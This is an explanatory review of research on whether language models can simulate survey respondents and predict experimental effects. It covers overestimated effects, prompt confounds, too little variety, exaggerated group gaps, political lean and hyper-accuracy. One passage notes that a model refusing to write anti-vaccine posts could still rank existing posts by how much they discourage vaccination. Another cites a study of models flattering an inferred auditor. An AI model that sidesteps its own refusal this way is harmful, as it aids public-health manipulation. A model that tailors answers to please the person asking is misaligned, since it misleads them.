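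### Seventy survey experiments

The main test of this procedure is *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, which Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published in *Nature* in July 2026. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. They had GPT-4 simulate a representative sample's answers to each version of an experiment, then calculated the effects from the simulated answers.

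GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Memorised answers can't explain much of this accuracy, because the correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff. Leading open-weight models also did well.

In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed the published predictions and found a correlation of 0.81 across the 156 comparisons about which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported an older figure of 0.85 in their 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, which used an earlier version of the archive.

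Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy is a large experiment that tests many interventions against the same outcome, such as twenty messages that all encourage vaccination. The correlations were lower in this archive, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. One likely reason they were lower is that interventions with the same goal often work about equally well, which leaves smaller differences to predict. A campaign choosing among rival messages faces this harder task, so the megastudies better indicate how much a simulation would help it.

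According to Bickley, combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, so the model and the human forecasters must have made partly different mistakes.

### Effects in the right order but too large

GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to Bickley. The invented example below shows how much harm such overestimation can do even when the predictions are otherwise perfect. In it, four messages raise support for a policy by different numbers of percentage points.

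| Message | Real effect | Predicted effect | Error of the prediction | Error of predicting no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The correlation between predicted and real effects is 1, and the messages are in the right order. But the last two columns are identical, because a prediction of exactly twice the real effect has the same size of error as a prediction of no effect.

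Shao and colleagues calculated that GPT-4's average squared error in the real archive was only 10 per cent lower than the error from predicting no effect every time. When they rescaled the predictions for each study by a factor estimated from the other studies, the error fell to 66 per cent below that baseline. The two percentages imply that the best factor was roughly one half.

Success on other measures also looks weaker when compared with the same baseline of predicting no effect. Shao and colleagues counted the predictions they could show, from the data, to be within a fifth of a standard deviation of the real effect. GPT-4's unscaled predictions met this standard in 58 of the 156 comparisons. Predicting no effect met it in 72, because many real effects are so small that zero is close enough.

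GPT-4 still responded to the treatments. It passed 16 comparisons where predicting no effect failed, while a model that ignored the treatments but had the same random noise would have passed fewer than two such comparisons. Researchers who report that a simulation "matched" an experiment should say whether predicting no effect would have matched it as well.

Predictions like GPT-4's are still useful for ranking, for example to choose which of twenty draft messages to test on people. They can also be misused. Bickley notes that a model may refuse to write anti-vaccine posts but could still identify which existing posts would most discourage vaccination.

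Researchers need to estimate the size of an effect before deciding how many people to recruit, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, they need about 400 people in each group. If a simulation predicts 0.4 instead, they will recruit only about 100 per group, and their chance of detecting the real effect will drop below 30 per cent. An overestimate could also lead an agency to fund a campaign that isn't worth its cost.

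Halving every prediction is not a safe correction, because the right factor can differ between models and subjects. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate two experiments about social norms and climate change. In one of them, Americans read that 79 per cent of the public think people in the country should try to fight global warming. The effect on an index of beliefs about such norms was 0.351 standard deviations in people but only 0.065 in the simulation, so halving the prediction would have made it worse. They singled out this result after seeing the data, so it should be taken only as a warning that models can also underestimate effects.

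Researchers need human results from similar experiments to estimate the right factor. They can also use these results to fine-tune the model, as Kolluri, Wu and colleagues did in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* with data from 210 studies.

### Asking the model for the effect itself

Instead of simulating participants, a researcher can use a forecast prompt to describe the experiment to the model and ask how large the effect will be. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared such forecasts with those of 119 experts for one large experiment on emotions, gender and how people perceive others.

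GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for the experts' combined forecasts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. Matching a panel, as GPT-4 did, is harder than matching a typical expert, because combining many forecasts cancels out much of the individual error. But all the effects came from a single experiment, and a correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted effects were the right size. In a second study, participants from a university subject pool forecast more accurately when they could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4.

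Newer models seem much better at predicting the size of effects. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registrations and analysis plans of economic studies, nearly all randomised experiments. The models predicted each effect as a number with an uncertainty range. They had no web access, and the studies' results came out after their training cutoffs.

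The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Without rescaling, Astra's squared error was 47 per cent lower than that of predicting no effect, compared with 10 per cent lower for GPT-4 in the survey experiments. For Astra and two Anthropic models, the lines relating predictions to results had slopes of 0.86 to 0.90, where a slope of 1 would mean the predicted effect sizes were right on average.

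The two studies differ in too many ways to show why their results differ. Vivalt used stronger models, asked for forecasts instead of role-play, supplied the full study design and covered other kinds of experiment. Some questions were about what people do, such as whether visitors to a shop buy anything, so the results are only indirect evidence about stated preferences. The sample favours well-documented studies, which may be easier to forecast.

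The models also gave ranges that were meant to contain the result 80 per cent of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75 and 83 per cent of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so a researcher with money for only one experiment could use the ranges to find the question with the least certain forecast.

### When one change brings others with it

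An experiment isolates the effect of one change by keeping everything else the same. Gui and Toubia (2023) argue in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that a simulation may not do this, even when only one number in the prompt changes. If the price of strawberries goes from $3 to $6, the model may answer as though it were winter, or as though the strawberries were unusually good. Neither assumption is in the prompt, and the answer may not mention it, but both affect whether the simulated customer buys.

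Random assignment prevents this problem with real people. Those who see the high price have, on average, the same incomes and habits as those who see the low one. The model fills in a simulated customer's income and habits based on the prompt, so these can vary with the price.

Gui and Toubia varied the price of each of 40 grocery products from zero to twice its normal level in eleven steps, and had GPT-4o mini fill in details that the prompt had left blank. As the current price rose, so did the price the customer had supposedly paid last time, the price of a competing product and the number of days before the product expired. Although these details may well rise with the current price in ordinary shopping data, they should not in an experiment, because today's randomly chosen price can't change what somebody paid last month.

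The researchers then asked the model whether the customer would buy, and compared its answers with those of 991 Americans surveyed about the same products and prices. People bought less as the price rose, but the simulated customers bought more at first and then less, even when the researchers left out the price of zero. One possible reason is that the model gave products earlier expiry dates when prices were low.

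Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguity in the prompt. "The product is priced at $6" can mean that an experimenter set the price or that the customer happened to find it at that price. Statisticians write the two quantities as

P(purchase | do(price = $6)) and P(purchase | price = $6)

where "do" marks a value that someone has set from outside. The second quantity includes everything that usually accompanies a price of $6. Training text mostly describes prices that people happened to find, so the model may answer the second question when the researcher meant the first.

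They argue that no model, however advanced, can solve this, because one prompt can't produce the right answer to two different questions. That is true, but a researcher needs the answer to only one of them, so a model that always interpreted such prompts as describing experiments would work well for them.

People also fill in details that a description leaves out. A participant who sees an expensive cola may imagine an expensive shop, and the measured effect includes the influence of that assumption. A simulation meant to predict stated preferences should therefore reproduce the inferences people make and add no others. Gui and Toubia's comparison shows that GPT-4o mini's answers differed from people's, but not how much of the difference came from unstated details.

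Stating more details in the prompt doesn't reliably make the predictions more accurate. Adding demographics brought the simulated purchases closer to people's but didn't remove the problem. Adding the price of a competing product made the answers worse in a new way. Simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and never if it cost more, although real shoppers often don't look at the other price. The model gives details in the prompt more weight than people give them in a shop.

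Gui and Toubia found the same trade-off when they gradually expanded a persona from 14 facts to 30, adding traits such as financial literacy and attitudes to risk. The predictions became more accurate at first, then less accurate.

They propose instead to tell the model that the price is drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the randomisation. This reduced the error for every OpenAI model they tried, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, though the reduction ranged from 1 to more than 60 per cent. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the share of people who would buy fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still far too high for setting prices. Fine-tuning on people's survey answers reduced it to between 11 and 13 points.

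The two prompts also differ in more than one way. The original prompt tells the model that it is a customer, and the revised one that it is an expert in predicting customers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from switching from role-play to forecasting, or from learning the range of prices.

Telling the model the design also carries risks. Researchers hide the design from human participants to keep them from trying to give the answer the researchers hope for. A model told that price is under study may give it too much weight. The design could also lead the model to reproduce a published result, much as gpt-oss-120B conformed far more often when the prompt named Asch's experiment. For grocery prices, the lower errors suggest that the benefit outweighs these risks, but that may not hold for a famous experiment.

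### Familiar effects and new tasks

A simulation can reproduce a well-known default effect without predicting default effects in general. Researchers measure a default effect by offering two groups the same options but preselecting a different one for each group. If 60 per cent choose option A when it is preselected and 40 per cent choose A when option B is preselected, the default effect is 20 percentage points. The digital twins built by Peng and colleagues showed a strong default effect in a classic task and none in a new one.

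The two tasks differ in ways other than how well known they are, but the contrast shows why a researcher shouldn't take a simulation's success on a textbook experiment as evidence that it will react to defaults in a new setting, such as a new pension form.

This seems to conflict with the *Nature* study, where predictions remained accurate for unpublished experiments. The kind of treatment may explain part of the difference. Many survey experiments test messages, which usually contain a reason to change one's mind that a model can pick up from the text. A preselected option gives no such reason. It influences people partly because they are inattentive or want to avoid effort, and a model must have learned that tendency elsewhere. Predictions can also correlate highly with results across hundreds of effects and still fail completely on some of them.

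Other tests of classic effects have had mixed results. Gui and Toubia note that in the original Twin-2K-500 data, the twins reproduced only about half of the treatment effects from 11 behavioural economics experiments. Cui, Li and Zhou re-ran 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. *The AI interviewer* reports that GPT-4 recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, where the effect of one change depends on something else.

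Even the 76 per cent should be compared with the results for experiments that found no effect. Shao and colleagues point out that the simulations produced significant effects in many of these cases too. A simulation that exaggerates every effect will recover most of the real ones, along with many that don't exist.

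## Too little variety among simulated people, too much difference between groups

Simulated people tend to answer too much alike, yet simulated groups often differ too much, as they did in Pew's test of digital twins. Both can be true at once because variance, the usual measure of spread, has two parts:

total variance = variance within groups + variance between groups

Variation within groups measures how far people are from their own group's average, and variation between groups measures how far the group averages are from the overall average. Suppose two groups of equal size rate a policy from 1 to 7.

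| | People | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Group averages | 3.5 and 4.5 | 3 and 5 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance within groups | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance between groups | 0.25 | 1 |
| Total variance | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Share of variance between groups | 10% | 80% |

The simulated answers have half the variance of the real ones, but the gap between groups is twice as large. The last row, η² (eta squared), is the share of the variation in answers that is associated with group membership. A researcher who looked only at the total variance might wrongly conclude that the simulation had made the groups more alike.

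Low variance also makes results look too certain. The standard error of a group's average is the standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of people. If the standard deviation among simulated people were a third of that among real people, 100 simulated people would seem to give as precise an estimate as 900 real ones.

### How much variety is missing

In the mega-study of digital twins, Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers had a lower standard deviation than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. The difference was statistically significant on 140 of them. The twins' answers varied less even though each twin was given hundreds of the person's earlier answers.

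The researchers also measured the average distance between sets of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The full twins' answers were 0.132 from those of personas with only demographics, 0.175 from those of the empty persona and 0.252 from those of the people the twins represented. Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins stay too close to the underlying model's general answer and rely too heavily on demographics.

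The distances exaggerate this a little, because people's answers contain noise that no twin could predict. When the same participants repeated an earlier set of questions, their answers changed by about 0.18 on average. Model predictions contain much less noise, so two sets of them would be closer to each other than to real answers even if both were good.

Researchers should also want low variance in predictions about individuals. If a forecaster can't tell whether Ann will answer 2 or 6, the safest prediction is 4. If predictions have a correlation of r with people's answers, their squared error is smallest when their standard deviation is r times that of the answers. For the twins, r was about 0.2, so their most accurate predictions would vary only a fifth as much as people's answers do. A simulated sample made up of such predictions would be unrealistic because its answers would vary too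 little.

Adding variety can make individual predictions worse. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) adjusted digital twins' answers to personality questions until their distribution resembled the human one. For every model they tried, the twins' answers then correlated less with those of the people they simulated.

Some simulated samples are almost unanimous on questions that divide people, so caution in predicting individuals' answers can't explain every loss of variety. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) asked 640 South Korean personas eight questions about environmental policy and the country's low birth rate. The personas were balanced by sex, age, education and region, and each had a short life story. The researchers compared the personas' answers with two national surveys of about 3,000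 people each.

In the main test, the personas chose between two positions on each question. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol missed the real percentages by 31 points on average. Nearly all of its personas preferred promoting flexible work for parents over raising the cap on parental-leave benefits, compared with 61 per cent of real people.

The two-position format might have caused the error, since the real respondents had picked their first and second choices from five to nine options. Jang and colleagues therefore gave the personas the original questionnaire. The average error on the seven comparable questions was 31 points, slightly worse than the 29 points with two positions. On housing, 98.8 per cent of the personas put a dedicated supply of homes among their top two choices, compared with 33.7 per cent of the real respondents.

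The original format also let the researchers measure variety within very narrow groups. On the environmental questions, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 4 to 8 per cent of the time. Two GPT-6 Sol personas matched on the same traits picked the same pair 46 to 47 per cent of the time.

The life stories hardly affected the average error, which was 30 points with demographics alone, even though they should have helped to tell such personas apart. They could still change the answers a great deal. On one question, 76 per cent of the personas with only demographics wanted the government to favour renewable energy over recycling technology. Adding life stories reduced this to 12 per cent, while the real figure was 51 per cent. The stories made most of the personas switch to the other option, when an accurate simulation would have split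 them almost evenly.

### Groups pushed too far apart

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured differences between groups. They had two Claude models and two Llama models answer 26 questions from the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, using personas made from respondents' demographics. For the 19 questions whose answers form a scale, they compared simulated and human answers on η², the share of the variance in answers that group membership explains.

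Group membership explained far more of the variation in the models' answers than in people's. Political views explained about 10 per cent of the variation in Americans' answers about the roles of men and women, but 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. On confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5 per cent for people and up to 67 per cent for the models. Among real respondents, the share with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranged only from 13 to 24 per cent across seven political categories.

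η² can rise either because the gap between groups grows or because variety within them falls, so a high η² does not prove that the gap has grown. With the human averages of 3.5 and 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group, η² would be 50 per cent even though the gap matched the human one. Chen and colleagues therefore measured the gaps directly, as a company might when choosing which customers to target. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference between the highest and lowest group was typically 2.3 times the human one on the General Social Survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. The model also picked the wrong group as the highest in 50 per cent of cases on the first survey and 72 per cent on the second.

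These typical figures are probably too high. The human percentages come from thousands of respondents, while the simulated ones come from about 100 per question, and chance widens the gap between the highest and lowest of several small groups. If 100 simulated people were split evenly among seven political categories, and each had a 20 per cent chance of expressing great confidence in banks, the highest and lowest categories would typically differ by nearly 30 points even though politics made no difference. Small samples also make it harder to pick the right group when several are nearly tied.

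Chance can't explain the most extreme results. Real answers about whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people differed by less than 5 points between education levels, while the simulated answers differed by 74 points.

Asking for probabilities instead of single answers brought the overall distributions much closer to the real ones. On the General Social Survey, Sonnet's Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match, fell from 0.082 to 0.017. But its median excess in η² rose slightly, from 8 to 10 percentage points. Using a stronger model did not help either, as Sonnet exaggerated group differences more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in both surveys.

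### When simulated groups differ too little

*Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents*, an October 2026 study by the user experience (UX) consultancy Nielsen Norman Group, appears to contradict this. The consultancy asked 604 technology and design professionals to name the field that best described a piece of work, then put the same question to 120 simulated professionals on a commercial platform. About 70 per cent of the people and 84 per cent of the simulated respondents used a term for UX, the design of products around the people who use them.

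The results by job come from a secondary source, *Synthetic Users Match the Headline and Get the Segments Wrong* (2026), an AI-written article in Pipeline Mag. It reports that 44 per cent of real product managers used a UX term, compared with 93 per cent of simulated ones. It also quotes the consultancy's warning that synthetic data may understate differences between groups.

For product managers, the simulation reversed the difference rather than just understating it. Real product managers were 26 points below the human sample as a whole, while simulated ones were 9 points above the simulated sample as a whole.

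The study also counted about a dozen different labels among the simulated respondents and more than 50 among the human ones. Part of that difference exists because the human sample was five times as large, and larger samples contain more rare answers. The platform also sometimes reworded the question and conducted the survey as an interview, so the underlying model may not have caused all of the distortion.

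Pipeline Mag suggests that models may understate differences between jobs and overstate those between political or social identities. This may partly explain the results, but it can't fully explain them, because both distortions appeared in the South Korean test with the same kinds of groups. The table shows the percentage of each group that chose the first of two policies.

| Policies and groups | People | GPT-6 Sol personas |
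|---|---|---|
| Flexible work or higher parental-leave benefits: men, women | 53, 69 | 99, 100 |
| Tax benefits or cash for families: men, women | 57, 56 | 19, 3 |
| Penalties or voluntary efforts on the environment: ages 45–59, 60 and over | 55, 53 | 52, 32 |
| Adapting to climate change or switching to clean energy: middle school or less, college | 50, 71 | 100, 96 |

The simulation removed a real gap between men and women on flexible work and created a 16-point gap on tax benefits, where they hardly differ. On climate policy, it made the less educated group slightly keener on adaptation than the more educated group, when it is actually much less keen.

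Too little variety within groups can hide or exaggerate the gap between groups when people have to choose between options. Suppose a simulation gets the averages right for the two groups with average ratings of 3.5 and 4.5, but has a standard deviation within each group of 0.5 instead of 1.5. Suppose also that ratings follow a bell curve and that people support a policy if their rating is above some cut-off.

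| Cut-off for support | Support among people | Support in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% and 63% (gap of 26 points) | 16% and 84% (gap of 68 points) |
| 2.5 | 75% and 91% (gap of 16 points) | 98% and 100% (gap of 2 points) |

With a cut-off of 4, the group averages are on opposite sides of it, and most members of each group are on the same side as their group's average. With a cut-off of 2.5, both averages are well above it, so nearly everybody in both groups supports the policy and there is almost no gap between them. The findings of Chen and colleagues and Nielsen Norman Group are therefore compatible, even though one study found gaps that were too large and the other found signs that they were too small.

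A model that reverses the gap between two groups must also be wrong about the group averages, so low variety doesn't explain the error. Jang and colleagues compared 110 pairs of groups in South Korea that differed in the human surveys. GPT-6 Sol got the direction of the difference right for 49 pairs and wrong for 51, with ten ties. It did no better on larger differences. It was right for 14 and wrong for 19 of the pairs that were more than 5 points apart in the surveys. None of the other five models got more than half of the 110 directions right.

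Models did better in a test that included political affiliation. Jang and colleagues built personas from the records of people surveyed in 2017 about whether South Korea should finish two nuclear reactors, including the party each person supported. When real groups differed by more than 5 points, the models usually identified which group was more in favour. But their estimates of each group's support were off by 10 to 32 points on average, depending on the model. Shrinking every simulated gap by a fixed factor would not correct these errors, because some gaps are already too small and others are in the wrong direction.

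### Damage to the relations among answers

Social scientists often care less about percentages than about how answers relate to one another and to people's characteristics. In Bisbee's 2024 study, ChatGPT rated social and political groups, and its average ratings were within one standard deviation of the real ones. But when the researchers used regression to estimate how characteristics such as party related to the ratings, 48 per cent of the coefficients differed significantly from those in the human data, and the sign flipped in 32 per cent of cases. A flipped sign reverses the conclusion, for example about whether older people feel warmer towards a group than younger people do.

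ChatGPT has changed a lot since then, but newer models have related faults. Zhang and Ma examined these models with methods from psychometrics, the study of how well questionnaires measure traits such as extraversion. Extraversion can't be observed directly, so a questionnaire asks about several signs of it, such as whether a person is talkative or outgoing. Each item has a loading, which measures how strongly its answers are related to the trait.

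None of the digital twins matched people on these loadings. The loadings differed significantly for more than half of the items, and the twins' were often stronger. A real extravert may be talkative but dislike taking charge, whereas a simulated one is more likely to give the extraverted answer to every question. The twins' answers depend too much on a personality trait, much as simulated answers depend too much on politics and education.

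Models captured the broader structure better. In human data, the items fall into five clusters, one for each of the Big Five personality traits. Google's Gemma 4 31B reproduced all five clusters in one of the two datasets, even when the prompt contained only the task and no information about the respondents. Reproducing the clusters is therefore little evidence that a model has simulated particular people well.

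Twins' answers to an item can also vary too little even when the twins have a full personal record. One task asked people to predict a series of random outcomes, where one of two outcomes was more common. The best strategy is to predict the more common outcome every time. 30 per cent of people did this, compared with all of the twins, regardless of which of the six models was used.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė included several of these checks in their overall score for simulated Lithuanian employees. The best of 47 ordinary language models scored no better than a simple statistical model fitted to other respondents.

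A second sample of 100 real people scored lower than the best language models, but with only 100 respondents, the score has too much sampling noise to rank simulated samples against real ones. A study reporting that its simulated sample scored "as well as humans" therefore needs to show how much human samples differ from one another.

### Why simulated people turn out this way

A persona contains only a few facts, and the model's answer depends on almost nothing else, which can produce both too little variety within groups and too much difference between them. In the study by Chen and colleagues, each persona for the General Social Survey had seven facts, such as age, education and political views. When the researchers ran the same prompt twice at a temperature of 1, Sonnet changed its answer about 1 per cent of the time and Haiku about 3 per cent, so the seven facts accounted for nearly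 all the variation in the models' answers. Real people who share those seven facts still differ because of their upbringing, friends, jobs and other things the prompt leaves out.

Raising the sampling temperature is not enough to fix this. In the South Korean test, raising it from 0 to 1 left GPT-6 Sol's average error at 31 points, so the probabilities themselves must be wrong. The exaggerated η² in Sonnet's stated probabilities is further evidence that models overestimate how much demographic facts matter.

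Models may overestimate the differences between groups because they learn about groups partly from outsiders, who notice what sets a group apart and miss much of the variety within it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that a model told to speak as a member of a group tends to describe the group as outsiders see it. Writers seldom mention their own identity, so the text a model associates with blind people, for example, may well have been written by sighted people.

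The researchers tested four models in studies with 3,200 participants, covering 16 demographic identities. They concluded that models misrepresent groups and understate the differences among their members. They also objected that identity-based prompts can imply that everyone in a group shares some essential nature.

The outsider's view doesn't explain the South Korean result on housing, where nearly all personas made the same choice whatever their group. Instruction tuning is a more likely cause, because it trains a model to give the response raters prefer rather than the range of responses people would give. In SimBench, a 2025 benchmark that tests models against many datasets of human answers, instruction-tuned models predicted answers better than base models on questions where most people agree, but worse on questions where answers vary widely.

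This is what would happen if instruction tuning made models too confident. Suppose a model predicts that 98 per cent of people will say "yes". If the real figure is 90 per cent, the prediction is off by only 8 points, but if it is 55 per cent, the prediction is off by 43.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the variety in a base model's answers may have little to do with how real people differ, so switching to a base model is not a simple fix.

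## Which way the errors lean, and whose answers are predicted worst

Simulated answers often cluster to one side of the human average, which makes their low variety a bigger problem than if they clustered around it. Some of these errors go in the same direction on many questions, while others change direction from one topic to the next.

### Social and political lean

In the mega-study of digital twins, Peng and colleagues compared the twins' average answers with those of their human counterparts. The twins were more likely to answer that people are fair and can be trusted. Their answers also expressed more support for government regulation of fees and surcharges, more willingness to pay taxes to improve health care for everyone, and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm. They rated online targeting as less intrusive.

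The twins' support for regulation and taxes suggests a left lean, but they also agreed more than the humans did that people should take care of themselves. Peng and colleagues describe the twins' views as "pro-human" and "pro-technology". Neither label fits every result, since the twins rated ideas as less creative when they came from humans. The researchers picked these examples from 31 planned comparisons after seeing the results, so the pattern still needs a test on new questions.

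The evidence for a left lean is stronger when models answer without a persona. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 293 survey questions that clearly divided Americans by party, each model answered more like Democrats than Republicans 75 to 82 per cent of the time.

A lean in these default answers may not carry over to role-play, because a persona can change the answers substantially. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, asked GPT-4.1 mini ten questions from the American National Election Studies. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real answers was 0.265 with no description of the person, 0.186 with a persona that left out party and ideology, and 0.090 with a persona that included both.

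Role-play can still drift left. Li and colleagues had models write personas, which became more Democratic as the models added detail. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models debated one another as a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American. The Republicans moved towards the centre, while the others mostly kept their positions.

Errors in forecasts are less regular. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) reports that many models put Kamala Harris's favourable rating at 60 to 80 per cent or more during the 2024 campaign, when polls showed a nearly even split. For Donald Trump, the errors were 5 to 10 points, and their direction depended on which polls the forecasts were compared with. A uniform bias towards Democrats would have made the models underestimate Trump as consistently as they overestimated Harris. The study suggests that the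 models may instead have had different amounts of information about the two candidates.

In *Machine Bias*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) found that models' answers on each topic varied little and were strongly biased, but the direction of the bias changed at random from one topic to the next. This contradicts what *Synthetic social data* (2025) calls the "social bias hypothesis", that models mainly reflect the views of dominant groups.

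The two sets of findings are compatible if the lean appears only on questions that divide American parties. A model could be 20 points too far left on taxes and 20 points too far right on policing, which averages out to no lean. Correcting every answer by the same amount would then make half of them worse.

### Answers that look good

People tend to give survey answers that others would approve of, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. A simulation of what people say should reproduce this bias. But Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers correlated less with people's when one answer was clearly more desirable, and the twins seemed to pick that answer more often.

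Chapala and colleagues measured the excess directly. They labelled the most socially desirable answer to nine of their ten questions and calculated a gap:

gap = (model's score − people's score) ÷ range of the score

For questions with unordered options, the score is the share choosing the desirable answer, and the range is 1. For example, on whether the government should spend more, less or the same on helping people pay for health insurance, the desirable answer is "more". If 60 per cent of people and 80 per cent of personas choose it, the gap is 0.20. For rating scales, the score is the average answer, with higher numbers being more desirable. A positive gap means the model's answers are more desirable than people's, even though people have already shaded theirs in that direction.

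| Model | Average gap | Average size of the gap, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.19 | 0.20 |

GPT-4.1 mini overshot on eight of the nine questions, so its two figures are almost the same. The larger Llama model overshot on some questions and undershot on others. For example, its personas supported gay marriage less often than real respondents did.

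The answer labelled desirable was also the more left-wing one on all nine questions, so it is hard to tell a bias toward desirable answers from a bias toward left-wing ones. Left and right differed little on only two questions, those about drug addiction and gender roles. GPT-4.1 mini's gap was 0.30 on drug addiction and −0.05 on gender roles. The bias can therefore appear without a strong political divide, but two questions are too few to show how often it does.

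Chapala and colleagues also tried a standard remedy from human surveys, which is to promise that nobody will judge the answers and ask for sincerity. This increased the average size of the gap by 0.065 with GPT-4.1 mini. Asking "How would this respondent assess…?" instead of asking for the persona's own opinion reduced the gap by 0.043 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.064 for the smaller Llama model, but didn't help the larger one.

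### Too much knowledge and too much logic

Aher and colleagues found an early version of another error when they asked simulated participants ten general-knowledge questions, such as how many bones an adult has. With ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median answer and both quartiles were exactly right, which they called hyper-accuracy distortion. It also appeared when they asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old thinking about a trip to the moon, in which the child divided 238,900 miles by 60 miles per hour and got 3,982 hours.

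Newer models still answer more questions correctly than the people they are playing. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), real fifth-graders answered 69 per cent of a set of questions correctly. When playing a fifth-grader, GPT-5.4 got 97 per cent right and Gemini 3.7 Flash got 98.5 per cent.

The same error can distort preference research about products, for example when a company wants to know how people who have never heard of its brand would react to it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, compared personas' ratings of real items with their ratings of matched stand-ins. The personas rated well-regarded real items differently from the stand-ins even when the prompt said the personas had never heard of them. The researchers had no ratings from real people who had never heard of the items, so some of the difference could come from imperfect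 matching.

The twins in the mega-study tended to have perfect knowledge on questions with a correct answer, for example about fees and surcharges. They were also too consistent in their choices. Suppose a shopper is deciding between a slow laptop for $400 and a fast one for $800. Two kinds of third option make people more likely to choose the $800 laptop:

- In the attraction effect, the third option is clearly worse than the $800 laptop, such as a slightly slower one for $850. Hardly anyone wants it, but it makes the $800 laptop look good.
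- In the compromise effect, the third option is more extreme, such as an even faster laptop for $1,200. The $800 laptop is now in the middle and seems a safe choice.

Neither addition changes the first two laptops, so a consistent shopper who preferred the $400 one would still prefer it to the $800 one. Peng and colleagues found neither effect in the twins. A company that used twins to plan its product range would miss how adding one product changes the sales of another.

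Models make a similar mistake when forecasting other people's choices. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used 9,831 choices between gambles. Someone might choose between $40 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of $100. The gamble has the higher expected value, $50, but many people would take the $40.

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices, it overestimated how closely they follow the rule of always taking the higher expected value. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices, and a correlation of only 0.61 with the choices themselves. Without reasoning, its predictions followed the rule much less (0.28) but also matched people's choices less well (0.48). When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose,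 its answers were less rational and closer to what humans had chosen.

People also overestimate how rational others are. In a second task, Liu and colleagues compared the preferences that GPT-4o and people inferred from someone's choices, and found a correlation of 0.97. A simulated shopper can therefore seem realistic to a researcher but choose differently from real shoppers.

### Missing "don't know" answers

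Simulated respondents hardly ever say "don't know", as Verasight's first test showed. The prompts in its second test listed "Don't know/not sure" as an option for presidential approval and voting intention. When each person's view of tariffs was added to the prompts, the model matched individuals' answers better but some totals became less accurate, probably because the model gave undecided people a definite opinion.

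One likely cause is that "don't know" is seldom anyone's most probable answer. If every persona has a 5 per cent chance of answering "don't know" and the model always gives the most probable answer, the simulated sample will contain no "don't know" answers.

Many studies can't detect this error because they remove people's non-answers before scoring. Chapala and colleagues removed between 0.3 and 13.7 per cent of the human responses, depending on the question. Suppose 43 per cent of people support a policy, 43 per cent oppose it and 14 per cent don't know. Without the last group, the split is 50 to 50. If a simulation counts everyone who doesn't know as a supporter, it will predict 57 to 43, and the seven-point error will look like a political lean.

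### Whose answers the models predict worst

Peng and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each twin's accuracy from the person's demographics, then varied one characteristic at a time to find out whose twins were least accurate. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.

The twins may predict moderates better because the twins' answers vary little and stay near the middle, close to the answers moderates give. Education could matter partly because better-educated people answer more consistently, which would make them easier for any method to predict. Comparing the groups' normalised accuracy would show how much of the difference remains after accounting for consistency.

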